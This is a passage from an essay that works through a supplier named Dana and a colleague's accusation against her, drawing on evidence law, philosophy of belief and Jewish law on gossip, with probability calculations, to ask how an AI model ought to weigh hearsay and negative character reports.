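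Courts ask anyone who testifies about reputation to show that they know the community well. They even accept "I never heard anything against him" as evidence of good reputation, but only from someone close enough to the person to have heard any bad rumours. An assistant that searches for complaints about Dana and finds none can sensibly apply the same test. The lack of complaints is evidence in Dana's favour if Dana has hundreds of reviews, but it is almost no evidence if there are only two.

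When a statement has passed through several people, Rule 805 requires each link in the chain to satisfy its own hearsay exception. The chain can be any length, but a single link that fits no exception excludes the whole statement. Rule 807 is a last resort for statements that fit no listed exception. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and be better evidence on its point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. The colleague's remark would almost certainly fail, since the workshop could call the colleague to testify. The party must also give advance notice of the statement's substance and the speaker's name, which would rule out most anonymous reviews.

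Here is how several uses of the evidence would probably fare in a federal civil trial if the judge did not exclude them under Rule 403.

| Evidence | What it is meant to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague testifies that Dana is dishonest | Dana falsified the date | Excluded (Rule 404) |
| The colleague testifies that Dana is untruthful | The jury should doubt Dana's testimony | Admitted (Rule 608) |
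| The user repeats the colleague's opinion | The jury should doubt Dana's testimony | Excluded (Rule 802) |
| The user, who knows the trade well, describes Dana's reputation for lying | The jury should doubt Dana's testimony | Admitted (Rules 608 and 803) |
| The user repeats the colleague's opinion | The colleague dislikes Dana, if that matters to the case | Admitted, since it is not hearsay for this purpose |

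The newest change to the code makes questioning the witness more important and the oath less so. Suppose the colleague testifies that Dana has always been honest, after telling the user the opposite. Until this month, the jury could use the earlier remark as evidence that Dana had been dishonest only if the colleague had made it under penalty of perjury, at a proceeding or in a deposition. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition, effective December 1, 2026, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had recommended. An inconsistent earlier statement is now exempt from the hearsay rule as long as the person who made it testifies and the lawyers can question them about it. The remark must still satisfy the character rules. But if questioning is what makes an earlier remark safe to use, an assistant should worry more that nobody has questioned the colleague than that the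 colleague never swore an oath.

### Why courts exclude evidence they think relevant

*Michelson* is the classic explanation of the character rules, although it predates the federal code. Solomon Michelson, on trial for bribing a federal revenue agent, admitted paying the money but said the agent had demanded it. The jury had to decide whether to believe him or the agent. Five witnesses testified to Michelson's good reputation, and the prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard of his 1920 arrest for receiving stolen goods. None had. The judge told the jurors three times that the question tested only the witnesses' knowledge of his reputation. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

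Jackson writes in his opinion that a bad character can make guilt more likely, but the prosecution may not begin by proving it because such evidence is said to "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors may prejudge a person with a bad record, leaving that person without a fair chance to answer the particular charge. The exclusion also prevents unfair surprise, since a defendant prepared to discuss one bribe cannot be ready to discuss every other episode of the last thirty years.

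If jurors overreact to such evidence, excluding it makes their judgments more accurate only when hearing it would leave them further from the truth than ignoring it. In the previous section's example, the chance that Dana was unreliable was 10% before the colleague's complaint and about 53% after it. A listener who ignores the complaint is therefore about 43 percentage points too low, and one who takes it into account does worse only by becoming more than 95% sure that Dana is unreliable. If the complaint has passed through six relays, the correct figure is only about 13%, and a listener who goes above roughly 15% would have done better to ignore it.

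This argument supports the second view most strongly for rumours that have passed through many people. An assistant should update on them so little that almost any natural reaction is too large. The argument is much weaker for the colleague's firsthand experience, where ignoring the complaint is itself a large mistake.

Justice Wiley Rutledge, who dissented in *Michelson*, thought the ban on the prosecution's use of bad character had a different basis. He wrote that the criminal law punishes people for particular acts and does not send someone to prison "because he is generally a bad man". This reason would hold even if jurors weighed character perfectly, and it has some force for the workshop too. If Dana's reputation as a liar led the user to refuse to pay for parts that had arrived safely, Dana would lose money because of that reputation rather than any fault in the order. But asking for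 a tracking number doesn't punish anyone, so Rutledge's reason gives no ground for leaving that request out.

Both the majority and the dissent worried that merely asking a question could prejudice jurors. In a passage that the lower court had quoted, the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore complained that lawyers asked about old misconduct only to plant the idea, and didn't care if the witness said no. The trial judge in *Michelson* had guarded against this by checking, away from the jury, that the 1920 arrest had really happened. Jackson admitted that the check was odd, because the question was supposed to be about what people had heard, and a rumour is part of someone's reputation whether or not it is true. He approved of it anyway, since jurors would probably assume that the arrest was real. If an assistant asks the user whether Dana has ever faced fraud charges, when nothing suggests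 it, the user may likewise become more suspicious of Dana.

Jackson also retold an old murder case in which a woman testified that the defendant had a reputation for peace and quiet. A lawyer asked whether she had heard that he had shot anybody, and how many. "Three or four", she said, and named two of them, but she still insisted that his character was good. The jury apparently gave more weight to the shootings she reported than to her opinion of him. A claim like "Dana is a liar" can also be a poor match for the facts behind it, which might be only that one parcel was late.

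### England's more permissive rules

English law shows that courts can admit far more of this evidence and still control it. In *A Practical Guide to Bad Character Evidence for Criminal Practitioners*, Rao (2025) gives a reason for caution similar to Jackson's. Parliament regulates inferences from character because people have often failed to control their prejudices adequately. Yet the official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* describe its approach to defendants as "inclusionary". Evidence of a defendant's bad character was generally inadmissible before the Act, which admits relevant evidence through listed routes and lets the court exclude it in certain circumstances if fairness requires.

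The Act's definition of bad character is broad. As the notes to section 98 explain, it covers evidence of misconduct or of a disposition towards it, and misconduct includes "other reprehensible behaviour" as well as crimes. Section 99 abolished the old common-law rules on the subject, though the Crown Prosecution Service's *Bad Character Evidence* points out that reputation survives as a way of proving bad character. The notes to section 101 list seven routes for evidence against a defendant:

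- all the parties agree to it
- the defendant introduces it
- the court needs it to make sense of the rest of the case
- it bears on a significant point that the prosecution and the defence dispute
- it helps substantially to settle a significant dispute between co-defendants
- it corrects a false impression the defendant has given
- the defendant has attacked someone else's character.

The fourth route is the widest. Under section 103, the issues between defendant and prosecution can include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged or to be untruthful. So an English jury may sometimes make the inference that Rule 404 forbids.

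Someone who isn't a defendant gets more protection. If Dana were only a witness in a criminal trial, section 100 would admit evidence of Dana's bad character if all the parties agreed, if it was important explanatory evidence, or if it had substantial value on a matter of substantial importance to the case. To judge that value, the court considers how many incidents there were, what they involved and when they happened. The workshop colleague's word "liar", with no incident attached, would be hard to assess on any of these points.

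English criminal courts treat hearsay in a similar way. Under section 114, in Part 11 of the Act, a court can admit a hearsay statement that fits no other category if it is satisfied that this is in the interests of justice. Judges must consider, among other things, how reliable the speaker seems, whether the speaker could testify instead, and how hard it would be for the other side to challenge the statement. Section 121 sets a higher bar for hearsay that has passed through more than one person. English civil courts, which would hear a dispute about a shipment, are less strict. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the exclusion of hearsay, so judges decide how much weight to give it, considering such things as a motive to misrepresent. An assistant that ignored all hearsay would therefore be stricter than the English court most likely to hear Dana's case.

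### The dispute among legal scholars

Few lawyers defend the American rules as a tidy system. Jackson called much of the law on character "archaic, paradoxical and full of compromises", and defended it only as a clumsy arrangement that experienced judges could make work. He also quoted Judge Learned Hand's suggestion that a jury will use evidence of good character more sensibly the less it hears about why it may consider that evidence.

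Justin Sevier, a legal scholar who studies evidence law through psychology experiments, argues in *Popularizing Hearsay* (2016) that the best defence of the hearsay rule rests less on the accuracy of verdicts, which is the usual argument, than on whether the public sees a trial as fair and its result as legitimate. People may object to a conviction that rests on an absent accuser even if the accuser was probably right. This defence is hard to apply to an assistant, since nobody has to accept its note about a delivery as the verdict of a public institution. It would apply better if a large company used one assistant to decide which suppliers could bid for its contracts.

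Steven Goode argues in *It's Time to Put Character Back into the Character-Evidence Rule* (2021) that courts wrongly treat every argument from a person's tendencies as an argument from character. He would apply the ban only to inferences that depend on character. If Goode is right, "Dana often misreads the tracking page" may not be character evidence, because it describes a tendency without moral judgment. This would greatly narrow the second view. An assistant following it would still disregard a claim that someone is a liar, but could consider much of what colleagues know about each other.

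Hillel Bavli takes nearly the opposite position, objecting that courts already admit too much. The usual worry is that jurors give a defendant's past too much weight. In *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* (2023), Bavli argues that character evidence can also bring jurors' unconscious biases into the verdict, because listeners tend to use stereotypes to complete a story about what kind of person someone is. This is a problem for anyone who would count every report and trust careful listeners to correct for bias as they would for any other source of error, because listeners can't correct for a bias they don't notice. A vague word such as "unreliable" leaves much more room for unconscious bias than a dated account of a missing parcel.

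### How far an assistant resembles a court

Under Rule 104, the judge decides what the jury may hear and may look at inadmissible evidence while deciding. Rule 103 requires the judge to keep such evidence from the jury as far as practicable. The assistant has to act as both judge and jury. By the time it has recognised "Dana is a liar" as hearsay about character, it has already read the words and can only try to disregard them. A developer could imitate the court by having one model remove such remarks before a second model reads the email. But the first model would sometimes remove a warning that the user badly needed, and the second model could not detect the removal.

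Courts also rely on the opposing party to challenge evidence. On appeal, a party can normally challenge the admission of evidence only if it objected in time. Judges give limiting instructions when a party asks for them, and a prosecutor who wants to use a defendant's other wrongs must give notice beforehand and explain the purpose. Nobody represents Dana in the user's conversation, so nobody will point out that the colleague lost a sale to Dana last year, or that the courier made the March mistake. An assistant can partly fill this gap by asking the questions Dana's lawyer would ask, beginning with what the colleague saw.

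An assistant has fewer safeguards than a court, but that is mostly a reason to give an opinion less weight, rather than to exclude more than a court does. A court can safely hear the colleague's opinion of Dana partly because lawyers can cross-examine the colleague, and the assistant can't cross-examine anyone who isn't in the conversation. An untested opinion might deserve a likelihood ratio of three where a tested one would deserve ten, but any ratio above one should still raise the assistant's estimate.

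Another difference is that a court has to decide for one side or the other, usually once, and the burden of proof determines who wins if the evidence is inconclusive. The assistant can write a note to the customer that leaves the delivery date open, then update the note when the tracking number comes through. If it was wrong to suspect Dana, the mistake may mean one extra email. Advising the user to drop Dana as a supplier is closer to a verdict, so the courts' caution is more relevant there.

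Courts make a similar distinction. Under Rule 1101, nearly all the evidence rules don't apply when a judge issues a search or arrest warrant, considers bail or sentences someone. The search warrant is the most useful comparison, because its purpose is to find better evidence, and a judge may issue one based partly on hearsay. Asking Dana for a tracking number is a much milder way of finding better evidence. Courts also consider character in some serious decisions, since a judge choosing a sentence may take into account a great deal about the offender's past. And the rules never apply to what people do outside court, so a judge who excludes evidence of a supplier's dishonesty is still free to buy parts from someone else.

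The evidence rules also fit machine-generated claims rather badly. The hearsay rule covers people's statements, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks it probably doesn't apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and no one can cross-examine an AI process. The committee compares such output to expert testimony and worries that errors will stay hidden in the program. Its draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the system produced its result reliably, though in May the committee decided to study the draft further. By that standard, a subagent's line "reported to be dishonest" would need a good deal of explanation before anyone relied on it.

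In *Michelson*, Jackson gave another reason for caution when he wrote that appeal courts should rarely overrule a trial judge on reputation evidence, because so much depends on details that are hard to judge "from a cold record". An appeal court has only a transcript, so it can't see a witness hesitate as the trial judge can. An assistant reading a pasted email and a one-line account of the colleague's view is in a similar position, with even less information.

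### A rule for agencies that report on people

An assistant that summarises what others think of Dana is more like a background-checking company than a jury. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates these companies, and one provision, 15 U.S.C. 1681d(d)(4), deals directly with secondhand claims. It applies to investigative consumer reports, which employers sometimes order before hiring. These reports contain information about someone's character, reputation or way of life that an agency gathered by interviewing neighbours, friends or associates.

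Suppose Dana applies for a job, and the agency interviews the colleague, who says that Dana is a liar. The agency may not include this adverse information in its report unless it has followed reasonable procedures to get confirmation from an additional source with independent and direct knowledge, or the colleague is the best possible source. The colleague might be the best possible source if nobody else was in the room when Dana lied.

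The provision has no such requirement for praise. If the colleague had called Dana honest, the agency could have printed that based on one interview. The statute therefore makes a bad report harder to use than a good one, which is the reverse of the negativity asymmetry that might lead a person to let one bad report outweigh one good report. But it limits only what the agency may pass on to an employer, not what the agency's staff may believe about Dana.

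Asking for confirmation can have a large effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers, one colleague criticized 50 of the 100 unreliable suppliers and 45 of the 900 reliable ones. If an agency repeated criticism only when two independent colleagues with those same rates agreed, it would name about 25 unreliable suppliers and only two or three reliable ones. This would remove nearly all the false accusations, but also half of the true warnings. Likelihood ratios alone can't determine whether that is better, because it also depends on how much worse it is to brand an honest supplier a liar than to leave a buyer unwarned.

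## The view that thinking ill of someone needs more than ordinary evidence

Supporters of the third view think an assistant should need more evidence to believe something bad about a person than to believe something like a delivery date, because a false accusation usually does more damage. One email may be enough evidence that a parcel left on Tuesday, but concluding that Dana is a liar takes more, because a mistake about Dana's honesty does Dana an injustice. Philosophers who defend this view disagree about whether the injustice lies in the belief itself or in what people do because of it.

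### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, describe a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who gets through a reception without a drink. A guest spills wine on the alcoholic's sleeve, and at home the alcoholic's spouse smells it and visibly concludes that the alcoholic has relapsed. The spouse has some evidence for this, but the conclusion still hurts. Basu and Schroeder ask what the spouse should apologize for. Apologizing for not asking first, or for the look that revealed the belief, would be incomplete if the spouse still believed it. They conclude that the belief itself wronged the alcoholic, and they call this a doxastic wrong ("doxastic" means "to do with belief").

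If Dana is honest, apologizing for checking up on her while still believing she is a liar would also be a poor apology. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it never shows. In her example, a security guard, Jake, believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he does nothing about it because he hates his employer. Basu thinks he has wronged Jada anyway. Her explanation draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished between taking part in relationships with people and studying them from outside. In her view, we wrong people when we treat them as objects whose behavior we can predict.

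Marušić and White's *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) also builds on Strawson. Basu reads it as saying that people in a relationship are entitled by default to take each other's word. On that account, the user's main failing might be refusing to believe Dana about Tuesday, rather than having a low opinion of Dana in general.

Hurt feelings are imperfect evidence of a wrong. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* points out that someone who reasons badly typically wrongs nobody and owes nobody an apology. The hurt may also come from the spouse's lack of trust rather than from the belief. Basu replies that even when a slap shows ill will, the person who gave it owes an apology for the slap itself. The comparison is not decisive, because a slap hurts even without ill will, and it is less clear that a belief would hurt without the distrust behind it.

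Basu and Schroeder use doxastic wrongs to argue for a higher standard of evidence:

1. Some beliefs wrong the people they are about.
2. A belief that meets every standard for knowledge, except perhaps truth, wrongs nobody.
3. Some beliefs that wrong people have as much evidence behind them as ordinary beliefs that nobody minds.
4. So beliefs that could wrong people must need more evidence than ordinary beliefs.

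They support the second step by imagining the spouse saying, "I'm sorry I believed it, although my reasoning was impeccable." This is hardly an apology, because someone who reasoned impeccably seems to have nothing to apologize for. For the third step, they use the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian whom a fellow member of an elite Washington club mistook for an attendant. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so she had strong statistical evidence for her belief. If every belief had to meet the same standard of evidence and hers did not, many ordinary beliefs about the weather or the day's news would not meet it either.

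### Moral encroachment

Philosophers call the conclusion of this argument moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations partly determine how much evidence a belief needs. It doesn't depend on doxastic wronging, and Basu (2021) treats the two separately in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*. In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz defends a version based on actions. He compares two drivers who each vaguely remember parking legally. If Ava is mistaken, she may get a written warning, but if César is mistaken, a homicidal traffic officer will kill five people. Their evidence is the same, but Fritz thinks Ava may know her car is legally parked while César doesn't know that his is.

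Fritz calls this version moderate because it counts only the moral stakes of actions. In the radical version, the badness of the belief itself raises the standard. Hirvelä counts Fritz, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger among the moderates, and Basu and Schroeder among the radicals. Fritz objects to the radical version by comparing the badness of a belief to a bribe. If a demon offered to give a million dollars to charity if you stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, you would have a good reason to want to lose the belief but no reason to doubt it. Fritz argues that radicals can't adequately explain why the badness of a belief differs from the bribe. César's danger differs from it because believing something outright means relying on it in later decisions, and the danger affects whether that is safe.

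According to the moderate argument, a belief needs enough evidence for the decisions that depend on it. An assistant that believed outright that Dana was a liar would rely on that belief in later decisions without checking it again. It might advise the user to drop Dana, warn other buyers, or doubt every email Dana sent. The belief that Dana is a liar therefore needs more evidence than one that affects only Friday's delivery.

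A higher standard would change the assistant's conclusion less often than one might expect. Suppose outright belief normally requires a 90% probability, but a damaging belief about a person requires 98%. On the figures used earlier, one complaint makes it 53% likely that Dana is unreliable, which meets neither standard. Two independent complaints make it 92% likely, which meets only the ordinary standard, and three make it 99% likely, which meets both. So the higher standard changes the conclusion only when there are exactly two complaints.

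An assistant that accepts moral encroachment can therefore put the probability at 53%, as the first view recommends, and leave the question open. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that such an estimate does not wrong Dana, because adjusting a probability, unlike forming a belief, does not close an inquiry. But Moss thinks that even a belief about what is likely can wrong someone if the believer ignores the possibility that this person differs from others in the same group. Jada might be just as hurt to learn that Jake thought she had probably stolen the purse.

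### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists hold that only evidence determines which beliefs are justified. They can reply that the stakes in César's case change what he should do but not how likely it is that he parked legally. He should check the car because even a small chance of five deaths justifies the walk.

The same reasoning can protect Dana. Suppose the user would lose one unit by keeping an unreliable supplier, and that dropping a reliable one would mean a loss of one unit for the user and three for the supplier. After one complaint, the estimated chance that Dana is unreliable is 53%, whichever losses the user counts. If the user considers only the workshop's interests, dropping Dana makes sense once that chance exceeds 50%, so one complaint is enough. If the user also counts the undeserved loss to a reliable Dana, the threshold rises to 80% and one complaint is no longer enough.

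Other philosophers think morality bears on whether to suspend judgment, a step between weighing the evidence and acting on it. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues that the moral failure is the decision not to suspend judgment, and leaves the standards for belief unchanged. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, start from the idea that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude. On their view, practical considerations can favor suspending judgment about Dana without making the belief irrational.

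In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner argues that the examples used to support encroachment usually contain ordinary mistakes about evidence. The woman who took Franklin for an attendant at his club overlooked that he was eighty years old and that the attendants all wore uniforms, so her evidence was weaker than the membership figures suggest. Gardiner also imagines that the woman relied on someone who carelessly told her that Franklin worked there. That belief could be more likely to be false than one based on the club's demographics, yet the moral mistake seems smaller. The colleague's complaint is also testimony about a particular person, so Dana's case differs from the examples that make encroachment most appealing.

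"Liar" also needs more evidence than "unreliable" because some unreliable suppliers are merely careless. Suppose half are careless and the rest dishonest, and the colleague complains equally often about both kinds. The chance that Dana is dishonest is then only about 26% after one complaint, and no number of such complaints can raise it above 50%, because they can't distinguish the two kinds. An assistant that reads the evidence carefully will therefore be slow to call Dana a liar, even without a special moral rule.

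Gardiner thinks that encroachment also has strange results. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons because of racism, so a randomly chosen prisoner is more likely to have brown eyes than a randomly chosen member of the public. But beliefs about prisoners have higher moral stakes, so encroachment might allow us to believe that the member of the public has brown eyes but not that the prisoner does, even though the evidence about the prisoner is stronger. She also imagines a teacher who believes that half the class will do better than average but refuses to form any belief about the other half. An assistant would make the same mistake if it ranked nine suppliers as better than average and declined, out of kindness, to conclude anything about the tenth.

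These objections are reasons not to change how much evidence a belief requires, but the moral concern for Dana remains. An assistant can meet most of that concern by estimating probabilities accurately, choosing its words carefully, and considering what Dana could lose when it decides what to advise.

### The benefit of the doubt between friends

Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller think that the duties of friendship can conflict with following the evidence. Stroud argues that a good friend who hears a disturbing story about their friend will sometimes disbelieve it or look for a kinder interpretation, even against the evidence. Since rational people follow the evidence whoever it concerns, good friends must sometimes be irrational, a conclusion Stroud accepts. Keller similarly writes that "a good friendship sometimes requires epistemic irresponsibility" (quoted by Basu and Schroeder).

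The assistant is not Dana's friend, and Stroud doesn't extend this duty to strangers. But the user might be a friend who has seen Dana deal honestly for twenty years. If those years justify a prior of only 1% that Dana is unreliable, the colleague's complaint raises the probability to about 9%. The assistant should take the user's experience into account, which gives Dana a good deal of benefit of the doubt without any bias.

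Partiality itself would be risky for an assistant. Its closest relationship is with the user, so it would be inclined to share the user's grudges as well as their loyalties. Basu also acknowledges that abusive partners exploit demands for trust. In her example, Mary is cheating on Hannah and acts wounded when Hannah asks to see her phone. A dishonest supplier could act offended when asked for a tracking number, so the assistant shouldn't treat the offense as proof of innocence.

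### A presumption of innocence outside court

People often appeal to a presumption of innocence in response to everyday accusations. In *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, Bolinger distinguishes three things this could mean: a rule that the accused wins if the evidence falls short, an instruction to start as though there were no evidence either way, or a demand to believe outright that the accused is innocent until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise.

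Unlike a court, the assistant can usually leave the question open, but a rule for cases of doubt is still useful when the user has to act. If Dana's invoice is due today and the only evidence against Dana is a rumor, the user should pay it.

Starting with no evidence either way would be bad for Dana. Bolinger says that it can mean starting with a 50% chance that Dana is unreliable, and the colleague's complaint would then raise that to 91%. It would be fairer to start from 10%, the share of suppliers who really are unreliable. But if believing outright in Dana's innocence means giving guilt no chance, no evidence could ever change the assistant's mind, because multiplying odds of zero by any ratio still gives zero.

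Bolinger also points out that the presumption of innocence concerns what to assume without evidence, so appealing to it just after someone has provided evidence is unhelpful. The listener will take the appeal to mean that the evidence counts for little. If the user reports the colleague's complaint and the assistant answers that everyone is innocent until proven guilty, the assistant implies that the colleague is lying or mistaken. Asking what happened could protect Dana better without insulting the colleague.

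### What disbelief costs the accuser

Miranda Fricker's theory of testimonial injustice (2007) concerns the person making the report. A listener commits this injustice by giving a speaker's word too little credit because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. If the assistant discounted the colleague's complaint because the colleague spoke imperfect English, it would wrong the colleague and lose evidence about Dana.

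Bolinger argues that distrusting all accusations equally still harms people who have been mistreated, even though it might avoid that prejudice. Often the only evidence of a wrong is the victim's word, and the accused has a strong motive to deny it. Suppose Dana took a cash deposit from the colleague and gave no receipt. An assistant that refused to count anyone's unsupported word would treat the two of them alike, which would let Dana keep the money.

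Bolinger writes mainly about sexual assault. She cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Claire Ferguson and John Malouff in which police classified about 5% of rape reports as false. She also cites a survey of nearly 900 police officers, more than half of whom thought that between 10% and 50% of complainants lie. The 5% figure does not mean the other 95% of reports were confirmed, and it has no direct bearing on complaints about suppliers, where the accuser may be a competitor. But the comparison shows how listeners can sincerely think they are being cautious when they have overestimated how often people lie.

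Bolinger thinks we can take an accuser seriously without believing the accusation. She imagines a screen that shows the temperature in Death Valley 74% of the time and a random number otherwise. A viewer who sees "80" and becomes 74% confident that it is 80 degrees there has trusted the screen without treating the matter as settled. In her sense, believing a speaker means becoming substantially more confident in what they said and then investigating it, rather than concentrating on whether they are lying. An assistant whose estimate rises from 10% to 53% has believed the colleague in this sense. It can then ask for the date and the order number before it considers whether the colleague holds a grudge.

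In *#BelieveWomen and the Presumption of Innocence*, the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan denies that raising one's confidence counts as believing someone, although she also thinks full belief may be too much to ask of a court. The colleague might agree with her, since people who ask to be believed usually want more than "I now think it's 53% likely." But if the colleague is entitled to full belief, so is Dana, who says the shipment left on Tuesday. The assistant can trust both to some degree, but it can't fully believe both because they contradict each other.

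The accuser's interests also cause trouble for moral encroachment. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, show that moral considerations can push the standard of evidence for a belief in different directions, leaving their overall effect unclear. Concern for Dana raises the standard of evidence for the accusation, while concern for a colleague who may have lost a deposit lowers it. If the assistant's only rule is "be more careful when the stakes are high", it can't determine which concern should take priority.

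### Precaution without belief

Jewish law offers a middle position, under which someone who hears a damaging report about a person may take precautions without believing it. CCHF's *Action Without Judgement* applies this rule to two cases. The listener may suspect a prospective business partner and take precautions, and may not attack the reputation of a shopkeeper said to cheat. CCHF's *A Proper Mindset* also forbids hating the person the report is about.

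Taking precautions can be required as well as permitted. After Gedaliah ignored the warning about Yishmael, Yishmael also murdered a group of pilgrims, and Ohr Somayach's *Reject and Suspect* notes that the Talmud holds Gedaliah responsible for their deaths. The customer waiting for the parts is in a similar position to the pilgrims, though with much less at stake. The user may be willing to take a chance on Dana, but the customer hasn't agreed to share the risk.

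CCHF explains that the tradition sometimes lets a listener accept a report as fact if strong circumstantial evidence supports it, but only for a constructive purpose. If the courier's page shows that the parcel left on Thursday, the user may believe that the date in the email was wrong and tell the customer to expect a delay, but the page doesn't establish that Dana lied.

One part of the rule conflicts with the calculation. According to CCHF's *Acting Upon Suspicion*, listeners may not treat a report as even a "50-50" possibility, because the ordinary person is presumed innocent, and should tell themselves it is probably untrue. After a complaint straight from the colleague, the estimate was 53%, so an assistant that told itself this would be misstating the evidence. If the complaint came through the driver, the estimate was only 28%, and "probably untrue" would be correct. The rule is therefore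 a good guide to most rumors but not to a well-informed firsthand complaint.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps explain how someone can act on a report without believing it. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and to accept it is to adopt it as a premise in deciding what to do. He held that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial while privately doubting it.

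The assistant can suggest asking for a tracking number without believing that Dana is a liar. It only has to not yet accept that the shipment left on Tuesday. It could suggest that the user write, "Could you send the tracking number so that I can give our customer a delivery date?" This question is about the shipment rather than Dana, and would be reasonable to ask any supplier. If breaking a promise to the customer would be a hundred times worse than the trouble of asking, then asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false date exceeds 1%. That chance was already about 5% before the colleague said anything.

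Whether to make a more expensive check may depend on the accusation. Suppose Dana can't supply a tracking number and the only alternative is to send someone to the depot, which costs a tenth as much as a broken promise. The trip isn't worthwhile if there is a 5% chance that Dana's email is false, but it is at 17%, the chance after the complaint. The user would inspect Dana's shipment and nobody else's because of what the colleague said. Dana could reasonably dislike this, but it doesn't require the user to believe that Dana is a liar, since the email is still probably true.

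### When the precaution does the harm

A tracking request barely affects Dana, but other precautions can do serious harm. Rabbi Tarfon's refusal to hide the Galileans could have led to the deaths of innocent men. If the user places the next order elsewhere, Dana loses money whether or not the user believes the colleague. Levy classifies this as an indirect loss, which is reasonable for one buyer with a free choice of suppliers. But suppose Dana has twenty customers, and each hears the rumor and asks an assistant for advice. If all twenty assistants recommend another supplier just in case, Dana may go out of business even though nobody concluded that Dana did anything wrong.

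In that case, precaution still differs from belief, but the difference no longer protects Dana. The user would keep looking for evidence and would buy from Dana again if the rumor proved false, which someone convinced of Dana's dishonesty might never do. But that is little help if Dana has already gone out of business. Harmful precautions therefore need their own limits, and the Chafetz Chayim's conditions for telling other people about someone's misconduct would be a good start. Two of them, in Sefaria's *Chofetz Chaim, Part One, The Prohibition Against Lashon Hara, Principle 10.2*, forbid speaking if the same benefit can be achieved another way and forbid causing more damage than a court would impose. Applied to precautions, the first would have the user ask for a tracking number or place a small trial order before dropping Dana. The second would probably rule out cancelling a year's contract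 over one wrong date.

### Whether the believer has to be a person

These arguments concern people, and the radical ones may not apply to an assistant. Some critics think a belief can't wrong anyone, just as a tornado can't wrong the owner of the house it destroys, because people can't choose what the evidence makes them believe. Basu and Schroeder agree about the tornado but answer that people have more control over their beliefs than this suggests. For example, tobacco companies avoided the unwelcome conclusion that smoking causes cancer by demanding stronger evidence for it than for the alternative.

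An assistant can also demand more evidence for one conclusion than another, if its developer trains it to or a user asks it to. That may not give it the kind of control that would make it accountable to Dana. Basu's relationship-based account is just as hard to apply, because it isn't clear that an assistant can have a relationship with Dana in Strawson's sense. When an assistant drafts a reply or assesses a supplier, much of its work is also predicting people. Basu criticizes Sherlock Holmes for this habit, even when he only infers what somebody ate for breakfast, though she allows that predicting what people need can be a way of caring for them.

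Moderate encroachment applies more easily to an AI assistant, because it depends on the moral stakes of actions. The assistant writes notes, recommends suppliers and decides what to mention, and these outputs can harm Dana whether or not the assistant has beliefs in the full sense. Even if it can't be morally responsible for them, its developer and the user can be. The evidentialist's advice to count Dana's losses in the decision applies for the same reason. Both arguments have little bearing on a private estimate that never affects any output, which is the assistant's equivalent of Jake's silent suspicion.

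The moderate argument is stronger for an assistant than for a person because an assistant talks to many more people. Gardiner notes that some defenders of encroachment count the accumulated harm when many people make the same mistake. If Jake is too quick to suspect shoppers, the harm is limited to one shop, but a widely used assistant that is too quick to recommend dropping a supplier will repeat the mistake whenever somebody complains about one.

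## Whether a bad report deserves more weight than a good one

Supporters of the third view want people to ask for more evidence before they think ill of someone. Most people do the opposite and let bad information change their judgment more than good information of the same strength, which psychologists call negativity asymmetry. Some of this is sound reasoning and some is error, so an assistant that copied human judgment would copy both. But no report about character, good or bad, deserves much weight unless a person's honesty on one occasion predicts their honesty on the next.

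### What honesty on one occasion predicts

The classic evidence comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), for which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. In one test the children marked their own exam papers, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. Other tests let them peek during a task that required closed eyes, or exaggerate their athletic results. The correlation between one kind of test and another averaged about 0.23, where 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation.

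A correlation of 0.23 is weak but still useful. Suppose 30% of children cheat on each of two tests. At that correlation, a child who cheated on the first has a 46% chance of cheating on the second, and a child who didn't has a 23% chance. The first child is twice as likely to cheat on the second test, but will probably be honest.

Walter Mischel used results like these as the basis for a general attack on personality psychology. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he argued that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measure of a person, and that averages over many occasions predict each other far better. The standard formula for combining tests supports this for the children. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, the average of nine tests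 should correlate at about 0.73 with the average of nine others.

Epstein's reply is less useful for judging a single statement. The average of those nine tests would correlate at only about 0.41 with one new test, and even the average of an unlimited number of past tests would correlate at no more than 0.48. A colleague who has dealt with Dana for years may therefore know a good deal about how Dana's next hundred emails will turn out overall, but little about whether the one saying the shipment left on Tuesday is right.

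Past behavior predicts future behavior better when the situations are alike. Hartshorne and May found a correlation of about 0.8 between copying from an answer key in March and copying from the key to a similar test in October. That supports the distinction courts draw between habits and traits. "Dana has given me wrong dispatch dates" sounds milder than "Dana is a liar", but it is a much better guide to the Tuesday email.

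With the invented supplier figures, the truth of one email correlates at only about 0.15 with the truth of another from the same supplier, so the figures don't exaggerate how consistent character is.

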